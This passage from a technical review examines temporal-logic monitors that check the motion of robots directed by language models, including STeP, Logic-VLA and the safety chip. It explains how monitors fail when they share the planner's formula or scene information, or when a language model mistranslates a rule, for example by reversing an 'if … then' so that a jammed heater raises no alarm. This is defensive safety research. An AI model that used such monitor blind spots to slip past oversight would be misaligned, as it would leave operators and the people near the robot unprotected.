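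Two systems from 2026 use STL to help produce the motion. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.4 an instruction and a camera image. The model writes one STL formula for the whole task, using predicates from a fixed library, such as "the object is grasped". A program splits the formula into subtasks and attaches the lasting requirements, such as avoiding an obstacle, to each. Ten times a second, a controller plans the arm's next 1.6 seconds of motion. It follows a planned path but may depart from it to increase the robustness.

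A monitor calculates the robustness during the motion. If the robustness of a safety requirement falls below a threshold or the deadline for a subtask passes, the monitor returns the failed requirement, the time and the margin to GPT-5.4 for a new plan. In one test, a ketchup bottle blocked a drawer that the arm had to close. The record of robustness values showed that the drawer had stopped while still open, which helped the model infer that the arm had to remove the bottle. The arm succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with the record and in 4 without it.

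The main test used 49 simulated tasks with requirements on position, order or timing.

| System | Task completed | Requirement violated | Completed without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, a small VLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| Variant of STeP with a cost function in place of STL | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

STeP violated the requirement in about a quarter of the timing tasks. Torshizi and colleagues explain that the controller looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a distant deadline has little influence on it, and once the arm falls behind, it may be unable to catch up. On a real arm, in all four categories, STeP completed a larger share of tasks without a violation than the variant did, by up to 45 percentage points.

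STeP's monitor is not independent, because it checks the formula that the planning model wrote and uses the same information about the scene as the controller. If the model translates "to the left of the bowl" as "to the right", the controller will put the object on the wrong side and the monitor will report success. Torshizi and colleagues measured completed tasks and violations, but not how early the monitor's alarms came or how many were false.

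### Why a trained policy still needs a monitor

In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the neural network the STL formula as an additional input. They used an STL monitor to sort recorded flights of a simulated drone by whether they satisfied a given formula. The network first learned to imitate 8,886 satisfying flights. It then learned from 13,494 pairs of similar flights to prefer the flight in each pair that satisfied the formula.

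The drone had to visit places in a warehouse in a given order while obeying an STL rule about its position. Before this training, the network satisfied many of the formulas by chance, without receiving them.

| Formulas in the test | Satisfied before training | Satisfied by Logic-VLA | Tasks completed by Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 50.0% | 74.8% | 92.2% |
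| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% | 87.5% |

Task completion fell by at most 1.8 percentage points, but about one flight in five still broke its rule. The network outputs only movements, so it does not indicate which flights these are. An STL monitor could detect every violation by applying the same formula to the drone's measured position, as it did when the researchers sorted the training flights. Its result would not depend on whether the network had learned the formula.

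This need remains even when the network is trained harder to follow the rule. In another version, Wang and colleagues trained the network to maximize robustness. With a strong emphasis on robustness, the drone satisfied 78.8% of the familiar formulas but completed only 45% of its tasks.

### The test that is missing

No test from 2026 appears to have used an independent STL monitor to check the measured motion of a robot directed by a language model. STeP comes closest. The table also shows who wrote each system's rules. TRAC is the monitor by Alamdari and colleagues.

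| System | What it checks during operation | Logic | Source of the rules | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chip | Each action | LTL | Experts, with GPT-4 as translator | Simulation, real robot |
| RoboGuard | Plan | LTL | Designer's rules, formulas by a second model | Simulation, real robot |
| SafeTap | Each action | LTL with bit fields | Researchers | Simulation |
| TRAC | Past and predicted actions | LTL | Researchers and an existing planning benchmark | Text environments |
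| STeP | Motion | STL | Planning model | Simulation, real arm |
| Logic-VLA | Nothing | STL | Random formulas from templates | Simulation |

Kapoor and colleagues monitored recordings of real robot arms with embedding temporal logic, which cannot express a deadline in seconds. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people, with computer-checked proofs that the monitor follows its safety policy. The paper leaves timing rules, prediction and tests on physical robots to future work.

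Methods for such a test already exist. The model-based monitors of Yu and colleagues do not depend on how the controller chooses its inputs, so they could work with any language model, as long as the robot has few enough state variables. An engineer could run the monitor on a separate chip and connect it to a filter that alters the motor commands. A forecast with a conformal guarantee would be harder to justify, because a new request can produce a movement unlike any in the calibration runs.

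### When the monitor has the wrong rule

Most users cannot write temporal logic, so a language model often translates their rules into formulas. A program can easily reject a malformed formula, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces a monitor that runs normally and enforces the wrong rule.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) measures both kinds of error for a translator from English into LTL. The translator produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its formulas had the intended meaning. Automatic checks can also reject formulas that are trivial or impossible to satisfy, but 86.2% of the formulas passed all these checks, so at least two thirds of those that passed were wrong. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 15.4% right, but it dates from 2024.

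Newer models do much better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) finds that they translate many requirements correctly with only a few examples and no special training. But for one requirement, different models often reversed the "if … then".

The correct rule for the heater is "if the flow is low, then the power falls within three seconds". Such a reversal turns it into "if the power falls within three seconds, then the flow is low". With the reversed rule, the monitor raises an alarm whenever someone turns the heater down while water is flowing normally. If the valve jams and the heater stays on until the water boils, the power never falls, so the rule is satisfied and the monitor raises no alarm.

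Time limits add another source of error. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tests ChatGPT on five sentences that each have several possible readings. ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, of which 11 matched a valid reading, and it found no valid reading for one of the sentences. The most common error was to attach a condition to the wrong time. In an instruction such as "reach the dock within ten seconds and stay off the ramp for five", the five seconds could start immediately or on arrival. If the user means on arrival but the monitor counts from the start, a robot that reaches the dock after eight seconds can drive straight onto the ramp without triggering an alarm.

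When a robot receives new instructions while it works, an expert has little time to check each formula. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, built a translator that does not generate text and is small enough to run on the robot. One version answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, and builds an LTL formula from the answers. Every formula is well formed by design. On instructions for a mine rover, the translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model in the comparison. Schön and colleagues note that a well-formed formula can still differ from what the user meant, and their translator does not ask the user for clarification.

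The safety-chip tests show how translation errors affect a robot's behaviour. They used one set of rules about the order in which to visit rooms and another about handling household objects.

| Formulas | Rooms: rules obeyed | Rooms: tasks completed | Objects: rules obeyed | Objects: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated, not verified | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Verified by experts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

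The wrong formulas allowed some forbidden actions and kept the robot from completing tasks that the correct rules permitted. A proof that the monitor follows its policy, like the one in *LeanSafeHRC*, cannot reveal such errors because it does not check the policy itself.

Lasting safety rules can be set before the user makes a request, so experts can verify them before the robot starts work and leave only the task to automatic translation. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. An engineer can also run the formula on a few recordings whose correct verdict is known. Two recordings, one of an ordinary shutdown and one of a jammed valve, would be enough to expose the reversed heater rule, which gives the wrong verdict on both.
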